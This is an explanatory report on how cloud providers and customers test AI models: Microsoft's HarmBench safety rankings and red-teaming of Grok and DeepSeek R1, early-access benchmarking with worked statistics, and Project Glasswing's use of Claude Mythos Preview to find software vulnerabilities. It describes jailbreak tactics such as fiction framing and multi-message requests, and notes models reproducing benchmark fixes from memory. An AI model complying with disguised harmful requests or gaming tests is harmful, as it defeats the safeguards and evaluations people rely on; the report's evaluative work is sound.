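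In January 2025 many businesses wanted to try R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but had reason to be wary of sending confidential material to DeepSeek's own service. Microsoft could run R1 on its own machines because the model's weights are open. Microsoft (2025) said it designed its hosting to keep customers' data within Azure, and it sold separate tools to help companies control employees' use of DeepSeek's consumer app. For customers worried mainly about where their data went, the choice of host mattered more than any test of the model.

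Claude Fable 5 raised a different problem, which was data retention. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that Anthropic's other models remained available inside Microsoft under "zero data retention" terms. Microsoft left Fable 5 out of the menu in its employees' version of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, while its lawyers examined the new rule.

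Microsoft was partly worried that a competitor could see its plans or its customers' information, because investigators at Anthropic might read conversations flagged by the company's safety systems, as Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains. Privacy conflicts with safety here, because a developer that keeps no data can block a dangerous request as it arrives but can't look back over several weeks for a pattern of misuse.

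Despite its objection, Microsoft offered Fable 5 to customers of Foundry and GitHub Copilot while withholding it from its own staff. That is defensible if customers could read the terms and decide for themselves, and Microsoft holds other companies' secrets as well as its own. But the listing did not mean that Microsoft was content to use the model itself. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* describes a safeguard test by Amazon's researchers that led to the model's withdrawal and was separate from Microsoft's dispute.

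### What the safety ranking measures

Foundry also ranks models by safety, using a public collection of harmful requests called HarmBench. The requests cover subjects such as hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Each model's score is its "attack success rate", the share of requests for which it produces the harmful content, so a lower score is better.

Despite the name, Microsoft sends each request directly, without trying to trick the model. It switches off Foundry's content filters, so the score reflects only the model's own training. The lack of tricks is a serious limitation because a model that refuses every direct request may comply when someone presents the same request as fiction or spreads it over several messages, and the ranking would not show that.

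Two further tests, WMDP and ToxiGen, cover narrower subjects. WMDP uses questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to measure knowledge that could be relevant to weapons or attacks, and a high score counts against the model. Knowledge of chemistry counts in a model's favour on the quality index, even though much of the same knowledge might raise its WMDP score. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hateful text about minority groups, but a model that does this well may still write such text.

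Customers can plot safety against quality on a chart. Microsoft suggests they might choose the best-performing model that meets a safety threshold they set themselves. Many models don't appear on the chart because Microsoft benchmarks only a selection of text models, giving priority to those it sells directly. The full catalogue already held more than 1,800 models in January 2025.

People examine models closely even less often. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The company's AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ and neither number is a count of listings, but most releases presumably go ahead without an operation by that team. Microsoft has examined OpenAI's models more consistently. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*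 (2025) states that the pre-release review covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service.

### When red teaming changed a listing

Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure AI Foundry days after the model's release. *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) reports that Microsoft officials said R1 came with "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning". The company's own announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, calls the red teaming rigorous but gives no results, so a customer could learn only that testing had taken place. Microsoft switched on its content filter by default and let customers opt out. There is no sign that the tests delayed R1 or changed the terms on which Microsoft sold it.

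Microsoft was much more cautious with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. Its red team worked on the model throughout July, and one person described some of the early reports as "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft prepared a private preview for a limited group instead of a launch to all Foundry customers. Dataconomy relied on unnamed sources, but later publications support its main points. Microsoft says in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it spent a month working with xAI on the model's safety, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirms that a private preview came first.

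Grok 4 opened to customers in September 2025 with an unusually frank warning, and Microsoft has criticised later versions too.

| Model | What Microsoft reported | What it asked of customers or added itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than other models it evaluated and sold directly; lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks | Customers should use safety instructions and Microsoft's filter, and run their own tests |
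| Grok 4.1 Fast | Possibly higher risk of explicit or harmful content | Similar advice, plus a built-in safety prompt that customers cannot disable |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" than other models it evaluated and sold directly; higher risk of successful jailbreaks | Customers must use both safety instructions and the filter, and should run their own tests |

The conditions have become stricter. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the page for the first model, recommends the two protections, while Microsoft's *grok-4.3* requires them. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) describes the safety prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast, which goes further in one respect because it doesn't depend on customers to set it up.

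But Microsoft kept adding models that it considered less safe than the alternatives. It admits that the required protections for Grok 4.3 "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and offers the model as a preview. In February 2026, Moneypenny announced Grok 4's own move from preview to general availability, citing growing customer interest but no new safety results for that model. Red teaming evidently affected when Microsoft offered Grok 4 and what customers had to do, but it did not keep the model off the platform.

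Customers have to do much of the remaining work themselves. A large bank may have staff who can test Grok 4.3 for its intended use, but a small business buying through the same page probably doesn't. Customers also have to read the published evidence carefully. Microsoft says its chart shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for Grok 4.3, but according to its documentation, the safety ranking uses no attack techniques. Either Microsoft is using "jailbreak" loosely, to mean that the model answered a plain harmful request, or it has included a test that the documentation doesn't describe. The second would be more worrying for a customer whose users might deliberately try to defeat the safeguards.

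Microsoft refers customers to xAI's model card for information about xAI's testing of Grok. Microsoft can add filters and instructions around the model, but xAI remains responsible for training it.

### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a more formal arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the UK government. The companies established the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies gave the board a record of the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

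Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because it could add protections there and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, the protections included content filters, instructions to the model and a limit on conversation length. This review could catch problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as a search result that misled the chatbot.

The first stage worked only if both companies waited for it. Microsoft already had the model and controlled Bing, so the board could do little if Microsoft went ahead. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also told a US court in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed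 a version of the model in India before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think that model posed a huge risk, but wanted the companies to set a strong precedent for more powerful ones.

It is unclear whether the board still exists. The terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 give both companies more freedom to work independently. They also set up an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning broadly human-level AI. That panel would judge capability, whereas the board reviewed the safety of particular models before release. If the board still exists and OpenAI shares it only with Microsoft, Amazon would have no part in reviewing the OpenAI models it now sells.

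## How do companies try an unreleased model on their own work?

Some companies try a model on their own work before its release because cloud platforms rank models on the same questions for every customer. A law firm can't learn from those rankings whether a model will notice a missing clause in a contract. Companies that run their own tests need early access from the developer, and a test good enough to distinguish real improvement from luck.

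### Who gets early access

Anthropic lets a small group of customers use a new Claude model days before everyone else. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), four of them recount how they tested Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. They received a pre-production research version that Anthropic could still change. They had a few days to work out what the model did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their own users at launch.

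OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners" before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) reports that the Bank of New York tested the model for some weeks and also had early access to models from OpenAI's rivals, such as Anthropic. Leigh-Ann Russell, the bank's chief information officer, praised the quality of the model's answers and its "hallucination resistance", meaning that it made things up less often, but she gave no figures.

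Two months later OpenAI was far more selective with its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. It opened the model to about 20 partners, and the US government approved each one by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Partners also needed an account representative at OpenAI, which probably ruled out most small customers. OpenAI announced no date for general release, so this was more a restricted preview than ordinary early access.

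Microsoft needs new models early because it sells them inside GitHub Copilot. Model developers often give snapshots of unfinished models to the team behind VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, according to *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026). The team adapts Copilot to the new model, tests the combination and sends its findings to the developer.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its confidentiality terms in these accounts. Testers' results tend to appear on launch day, so testers presumably agree to keep the results private until then. It is unclear whether they are allowed to publish a bad result afterwards.

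Anthropic says customers' feedback directly shapes the version it releases, but gives no example of a change. A few days is little time for retraining, so the feedback may have more effect on settings or on the choice between candidate versions. If the model does change after testing, the testers' scores are for a version that was never released.

### What four companies found in Claude Opus 4.6

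Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had experienced lawyers try Claude Opus 4.6 and tested it on BigLaw Bench, the company's own collection of legal tasks. It was the first Claude model to score above 90%, with 90.2%, and it got a perfect score on 40% of the tasks. After a single query, one lawyer said the answer felt "smart and analytical".

The score is less impressive in context, because leading models, including Claude 4.5, had already reached about 90%, up from 60% for the models of 2024, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), published four days after the launch. When all the leading models score about 90%, the test can hardly rank them, though it can confirm that a new model belongs among them. Harvey was already preparing harder tasks when it published these figures.

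A model's score can also depend heavily on how strict the marking is. In May, Harvey (2026) reported that the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.1% on BigLaw Bench but only 10.4% on its Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model must get every part of a long task right. Opus 4.7 had scored 7.1% on the latter. The BigLaw Bench score may be the relevant one for a lawyer who will check and finish the draft anyway, but the Legal Agent Benchmark score is more relevant to a firm that hopes to hand over whole jobs.

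Testers at bolt.new, whose customers build apps by describing them, held back their first impressions to avoid influencing each other. They combined automated tests of bug fixing, design and other skills with hands-on trials. One developer had a faulty chart that the previous Claude model failed to fix in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. Eight searches of a customer database were running at once, and other requests were bypassing the limit on how fast the app could send them.

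Paulo Arruda, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, asked the model to move an item from one page into a menu. The model did this and added many details he hadn't asked for, which delighted him. Another company might consider the additions a fault, because somebody has to review every unrequested change. Ben Lafferty, also an engineer at Shopify, had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another. It carried over almost the whole specification in one go and checked its work against the library's existing tests. This is better evidence than Arruda's anecdote because the tests were written before the trial and didn't depend on Lafferty's opinion of the result.

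Lovable, another app-building company, ran benchmarks while its engineers built apps to get a feel for the model. Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead, returned to a side project about subway routes that earlier models had failed to complete. He said Opus 4.6 "went further than others" but did not say that it finished the project.

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the feedback was critical but names no specific fault in Opus 4.6, describing only the failures of earlier models. The closest thing to a drawback appears in a launch quotation from Jeff Wang, head of the coding company Windsurf, reprinted in Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. He noticed that the model "thinks longer" and considered this worthwhile on problems that need deeper reasoning. Longer thinking still costs more, because Anthropic kept the price per token unchanged.

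### Building a test from past work

Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, tested GPT-5.5 on a problem that one of his best engineers had already solved. Shipper had spent days trying to fix an app before asking the engineer to rewrite part of it. He then gave the model the broken version to see whether it would produce a similar rewrite. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.4 did not.

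A past task is useful because the company knows what a good result looks like and cares about getting it. But one task is weak evidence, and Shipper presumably knew which model he was judging. A company that wants a reliable answer has to test the model on many past tasks under fixed conditions.

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, has described several such tests. When it added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Copilot, GitHub kept about 100 software projects that passed all their automated tests. It deliberately broke the projects and checked whether a model could make the tests pass again. It also tested models on more than 1,000 technical questions. A second AI model graded the more complex answers, and staff regularly audited the grader.

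A newer collection, CheckpointBench, comes from programmers' real sessions with Copilot. According to GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, each session is tied to a fixed version of a public project, so every model starts from the same code. These sessions are closer to customers' work than planted bugs are. Because the code is public, though, a model trained later may have seen the programmers' solution. Kasper notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, after finding that models could sometimes reproduce the official fixes from memory. A company can reduce this risk by using private code and hiding everything written after the task began.

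The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, matters almost as much as the tasks. It controls which files and instructions the model receives, runs the commands the model generates, and passes back the results. In one comparison, GitHub gave every model and harness the same limit on text, the same reasoning effort and a two-hour time limit. It also switched off web access, which a model might have used to look up the fix.

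But giving both models identical tools is not always fair. Kasper explains that Claude and GPT models use different commands to edit files, and that Google's Gemini needs reminders to use its tools instead of describing what it would do. A new model may look worse than it is in a harness that engineers spent months adjusting for the old one, while tuning the harness only for the new model will exaggerate the gain. The sensible course is to do a similar amount of tuning for both models, then freeze everything before the scored test.

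GitHub used CheckpointBench and two other benchmarks to test HydraFusion, a system that divides coding work among several models. On CheckpointBench, HydraFusion came within 0.1 percentage points of Claude Opus 5 at an estimated 65% lower cost. GitHub kept the inputs, tools, time limits and grading the same, which makes the comparison much better than most. However, GitHub had repeatedly adjusted HydraFusion using the same three benchmarks, then published the results of the best configuration. Some of the apparent quality may therefore come from tuning the system to those benchmarks. GitHub could have measured this effect by testing the final system on tasks it hadn't used during development.

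Blind grading removes another source of error. A person judging a legal memo or a design may prefer whatever is new, while a program's automated tests give the same result whichever model wrote it. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, ran Opus 4.6 and Claude 4.5 models on 40 cybersecurity investigations with the same tools. In a blind ranking, Opus 4.6 produced the best result 38 times. Luck can't plausibly explain a margin that large, but a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner was each time.

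### Cost, speed and human correction

Two models that both complete a task can use very different amounts of computing. VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) describes a six-month test that repeatedly asked 30 models to write the word HELLO to a file. All of them passed most of the time, but the most economical model used 55 tokens on average and the most wasteful used 3,676, nearly 70 times as many. Some models planned first, or searched a folder they had been told was empty. The most wasteful was a "mini" model, so a buyer who chose it for its size might have paid more than expected.

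Planning is often worth the tokens on a long task, so this test alone isn't enough to choose a model by. The test does show why testers should record each of the model's steps as well as the result. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task, which matters more now that Copilot customers pay by usage.

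It is harder to measure how much work the model leaves for people. Microsoft measures this well for MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model it had already released. Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, reports how much of the model's code remained after ten minutes of editing, how much remained when the programmer committed the change (saved it to the project's history), and how many exchanges with the model came before the commit. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used 10% fewer tokens per exchange than Microsoft's model, but programmers needed 28% more exchanges before committing. Multiplying these medians, which gives only an approximate result, suggests that Haiku used roughly 15% more tokens per committed change.

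Those programmers had chosen their own models, and people who choose Haiku may use it for different work. Microsoft therefore ran a second comparison in which Copilot assigned the model. Haiku used 11% more tokens in total than Microsoft's model, and programmers assigned to Haiku were less likely to come back within two days. This is a sound check, but Xu publishes it only for Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini, whose code had survived less well than that of Microsoft's model. Xu doesn't publish it for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code, the two rivals whose code had survived better.

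Few companies have enough users for such an experiment, and before a release even Microsoft has to rely largely on its own staff. GitHub has switched groups of employees to a new model to see how it performs in daily use. A smaller company could have staff record how long they spend correcting each answer. It shouldn't rely on how often they accept the model's suggestions. GitHub found that a slow model may get a higher acceptance rate by offering fewer suggestions.

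### When a better score is not enough

Suppose a company gives its current model and an unreleased one the same 200 past tasks. The current model solves 124 (62%) and the unreleased one solves 136 (68%).

| | New model solves | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 106 | 18 | 124 |
| Old model fails | 30 | 46 | 76 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The new model looks better by six percentage points. Both models solved 106 of the tasks and both failed 46, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 48. The new model solved 30 of those, and the other model solved 18. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

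The company can also calculate the standard error of the gain, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. Here it is √(48 − 12²/200) ÷ 200, or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the six-point gain, from about −0.7 to 12.7 points. The new model could be much better or very slightly worse, so the company can't be sure from this test that it is an improvement.

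Testing both models on the same tasks narrowed the interval. If the company had given each model a different set of 200 tasks and got the same totals, the interval would have run from about −3.3 to 15.3 points. If the true gain is six points and the models keep disagreeing on about a quarter of tasks, the company would need a little over 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

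Repeating the test is useful too, because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. GitHub runs its smaller benchmarks five times. For one of them, it shows the spread between runs and says that most of the differences between harnesses fall within it. But its summary of the smaller benchmarks reports only the best of the five runs. If scores typically vary by two points from run to run, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the average. The average would have been more informative, though it would reduce only the luck in the model's answers. The same 200 tasks would still be a small sample of a company's work.

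The company can adopt the new model before it is certain of the gain, because six points is still its best estimate and it can usually return to the old model. Suppose the old model costs 50 cents a task and the new one 60. Over 200 tasks, the company pays $20 more and has 12 fewer failures to repair, or $1.67 for each failure avoided. That is worth paying if an engineer would otherwise spend half an hour on each one. The old model is still cheaper per solved task, at 81 cents against 88, so a company that looked only at that figure would make the wrong choice. If the true gain is zero, the company pays the extra $20 without avoiding any failures.

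Somebody should also read the 18 tasks that only the old model solved, because a few botched changes to a payment system could outweigh all 30 successes. Some serious failures are too rare to appear among 200 tasks.

### Why launch-day praise tells a buyer so little

Testers' results reach the public mostly as short quotations on the developer's launch page. If 200 early-access partners each ran the test above on a new model that was no better than the old one, about ten would see a gain of six points or more by luck alone, and about ten would see an equally large loss. The developer could fill its page with honest quotations from the ten that saw gains.

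Testers also choose which tasks to try. Pesant and the developer at bolt.new both returned to problems that earlier models had failed to solve. In the worked comparison, a tester who tried only such problems would report that the new model had solved 30 tasks the old one couldn't, but would miss the 18 tasks that only the old model solved. The old model might also have solved some of the 30 on another attempt.

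The developer then chooses whom to quote, and the people quoted often have reasons to praise the model. Early access is valuable, and a company that has just added the model to its own product wants that product to look good. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 quotes an engineer at Nvidia, which supplies the chips that run the model, as saying that losing it felt like having "a limb amputated". None of the customers quoted there describes a task on which the model did worse than its predecessor, though at least one of the nearly 200 partners almost certainly found such a task.

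Announcements also omit details of the testing. When GitHub added GPT-5.5 to Copilot, it summarised its early testing by saying that the model "delivers its strongest performance" on complex, multi-step coding tasks. A customer can't tell how many tasks GitHub used, what it compared the model with, or how much the model cost to run. NBIM's quotation is much more useful because it gives the number of investigations, the models compared and the ranking method.

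A selected sample can still be roughly right. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* quoted the coding company Cognition as saying that Astra achieved "state-of-the-art performance" on its internal testing benchmark. On launch day the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026) noted, but two points above Sol on its coding index, at about the same cost. Cognition may well have been right about its own work, but a bank or a hospital would still have to test Astra on its own tasks to learn whether the same was true for it.

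## What did large technology companies test in Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to search for security flaws in the software they build and maintain. Glasswing's members had months with the model and mainly had to decide what to repair, whereas the customers who tried Claude Opus 4.6 before its release had a few days to decide whether to offer it to their own users.

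### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at hacking to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model found, without human guidance, nearly all of those that Anthropic has described in detail.

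One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since fixed all these flaws.

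Defenders want to find such flaws first because an attacker who finds one can keep using it until somebody notices. If a defender finds it first, the developer can write a fix, called a patch, for users to install. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't updated at risk. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that the time between a patch and a working attack has collapsed. A useful head start therefore has to be long enough for developers to write the patch and users to install it.

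Anthropic also expected the head start to be short. By June it was warning that rivals could have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without protection against misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. It said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

A restricted preview partly avoids this problem by controlling who uses the model instead of what they ask it. This suits security work, where defenders and attackers may make the same requests. However, the developer has to choose which defenders get access, and everybody else has to wait. The arrangement also depends on every participant keeping its access secure.

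### Who received the model, and on what terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million generated. Microsoft's cost ranking assumes three tokens sent for every one generated, which would make the average price $50 per million. The credits would then pay for about two trillion tokens. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, they would be worth $2 million each, which would matter far more to a volunteer-run project than to Amazon. Anthropic gave a further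 $4 million to open-source organisations, whose software anyone can read and reuse.

Members could use the model directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Google offered it to a select group of its cloud customers (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Microsoft's Foundry listing, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), gave priority to defensive cybersecurity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were testing the model on their own software while distributing it to other approved organisations.

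Anthropic expected members to concentrate on four kinds of work:

- searching their own systems for vulnerabilities
- testing finished programs without seeing the source code
- securing endpoints, such as laptops and servers
- penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission

None of these tasks involves trying to defeat the model's own safeguards, so members' results say little about how strong those are.

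Partners signed agreements that limited what they could share. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share their findings with each other, other companies, governments, the media and the public. Because of the earlier limits, the lack of detail in the first weeks is weak evidence about how well the model worked.

### What AWS, Google and Microsoft reported

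AWS ran the model on critical code that its existing AI tools already review continuously. This is a demanding test because those tools should have found the easier flaws. Amy Herzog, its chief information security officer, writes in *Building AI defenses at scale* that the model still found "additional opportunities to strengthen our code". It also needed less guidance from engineers than earlier models did.

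Herzog doesn't say how many flaws the model found, how serious they were, or which earlier models AWS compared it with. The phrase "opportunities to strengthen" may include changes to code that no attacker could have exploited.

Anthropic's public list of findings includes one flaw in Amazon's software, in Firecracker, an open-source program that AWS created to keep customers' workloads apart when they share a machine. The flaw, listed as high severity, allowed writing outside the permitted memory on the host machine. But the list comes from Anthropic's own search of open-source code, so it doesn't show what AWS's engineers found privately.

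Google does not appear to have published results from testing the model on its own code. Its launch announcement presented the model mainly as another choice for cloud customers.

Microsoft (2026) said it wanted early access to understand new capabilities, reduce risks and better protect customers. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities*, the company planned to use Mythos Preview and other advanced models in its Security Development Lifecycle, the process its engineers follow to find flaws while they write software.

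In these accounts, Microsoft does not say how many flaws it found with Mythos Preview, but its patches offer some indirect evidence. The company said the number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time". CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft's monthly patch releases have repeatedly set records, and that internal documents show the company struggling to keep up with serious flaws. Microsoft is clearly fixing more flaws than it used to, but it also uses other models and receives reports from outsiders, so its patches are not enough to determine how much of the increase is due to Mythos Preview.

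### Microsoft's CTI-REALM test

Microsoft also tested an early snapshot of the model on CTI-REALM, a public benchmark it built. CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence, or information about how attackers work. The benchmark measures whether a model can turn a written report of an attack into a rule that detects the same attack in a company's records.

Suppose a report describes intruders who steal an employee's password, create a new administrator account and then copy files. The model has to find the report, identify the techniques the intruders used and work out which records would show traces of them. It then writes database queries and improves them based on the results. Finally, it writes a detection rule, which the benchmark checks against records of a simulated attack. The model earns points for the intermediate steps as well as the final rule, so a tester can see where it went wrong.

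Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* explains that the company chose 37 public reports whose attacks it could reproduce safely. The version it used to compare models has 50 tasks, covering Linux computers, applications on Azure's container service and Azure's wider cloud infrastructure. Microsoft describes Mythos Preview's result as a "substantial improvement". Ales Holecek, the chief architect of Microsoft Security, said the improvement was relative to earlier models.

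Microsoft published no separate score for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't judge what it meant by "substantial". It reports that Claude models took the top three places on the benchmark, with scores from 0.624 to 0.685, but doesn't say whether Mythos Preview was one of them. The paper describing the benchmark appeared in March 2026, so those scores may well predate the Mythos test.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Performance across the models was 0.585 on Linux but only 0.282 on cloud infrastructure, where the model has to connect evidence from several sources. An improvement limited to Linux would be much less useful to a company defending Azure. Removing the specialised tools also lowered scores by up to 0.150.

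CTI-REALM measures how well a model detects attacks, so it is a sensible way for Microsoft to decide whether to use a model in its own security work. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of how well it finds and exploits flaws, and a model could be excellent at one of these skills but mediocre at the other.

### What other companies found

Anthropic had promised a report within 90 days, and it published an initial one, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, 45 days after the launch. By then, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

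Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers, although Anthropic does not give the rate. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

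Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks. The later search found about twelve times as many, and it may have been harder because Mozilla had already dealt with the flaws that Opus found. However, Anthropic doesn't say how long the later search took, how much computing it used or how many people worked on it, so some of the increase may reflect a bigger effort.

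Mythos Preview was also useful outside software. It helped staff at one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Anthropic's best-known figure, more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, is harder to interpret. Anthropic first attributes them to itself and its approximately 50 partners together, but later in the same report attributes them to the partners alone. The difference matters because Anthropic's separate search of open-source code had produced 6,202 suspected flaws at those severity levels. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the partners' flaws anyone has confirmed or repaired, so outsiders can't check this total as they can check parts of the open-source work.

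### How many flaws were real, and how many are fixed

The most detailed numbers cover Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The search begins with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has checked them.

By 22 May there were 23,019 candidate flaws. Claude rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those. The reviewers judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That is reasonable if the checked findings were typical, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them.

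Anthropic has continued to update a public dashboard of how many flaws it has reported and how many have been fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May. Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November, which also include findings by Claude models newer and older than Mythos Preview.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
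|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate bugs and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Claude therefore rarely invents bugs among the findings the firms review, but the share that are new and worth repairing may be lower than 94%.

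An outside firm reviewed only 1,862 of the reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without this review and acknowledges that they may contain false alarms. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports because they want to see everything at once. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but somebody still has to confirm it, explain it and repair it without breaking the program.

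Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the programme's most persistent critic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This is a good reason to discount totals based on Claude's own ratings.

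His November analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It counts only 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger and 15 new fixes since September. The dashboard shows known patches rising from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic should explain why its two records disagree, but VulnCheck's claim that repairs have almost stopped depends entirely on using the ledger's lower count.

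VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger. These don't by themselves disprove the 94.2% figure, since a duplicate can still be a real flaw, but they make the search less valuable. Delay makes duplicates more likely because another researcher may find the same flaw while Anthropic's report waits in the queue.

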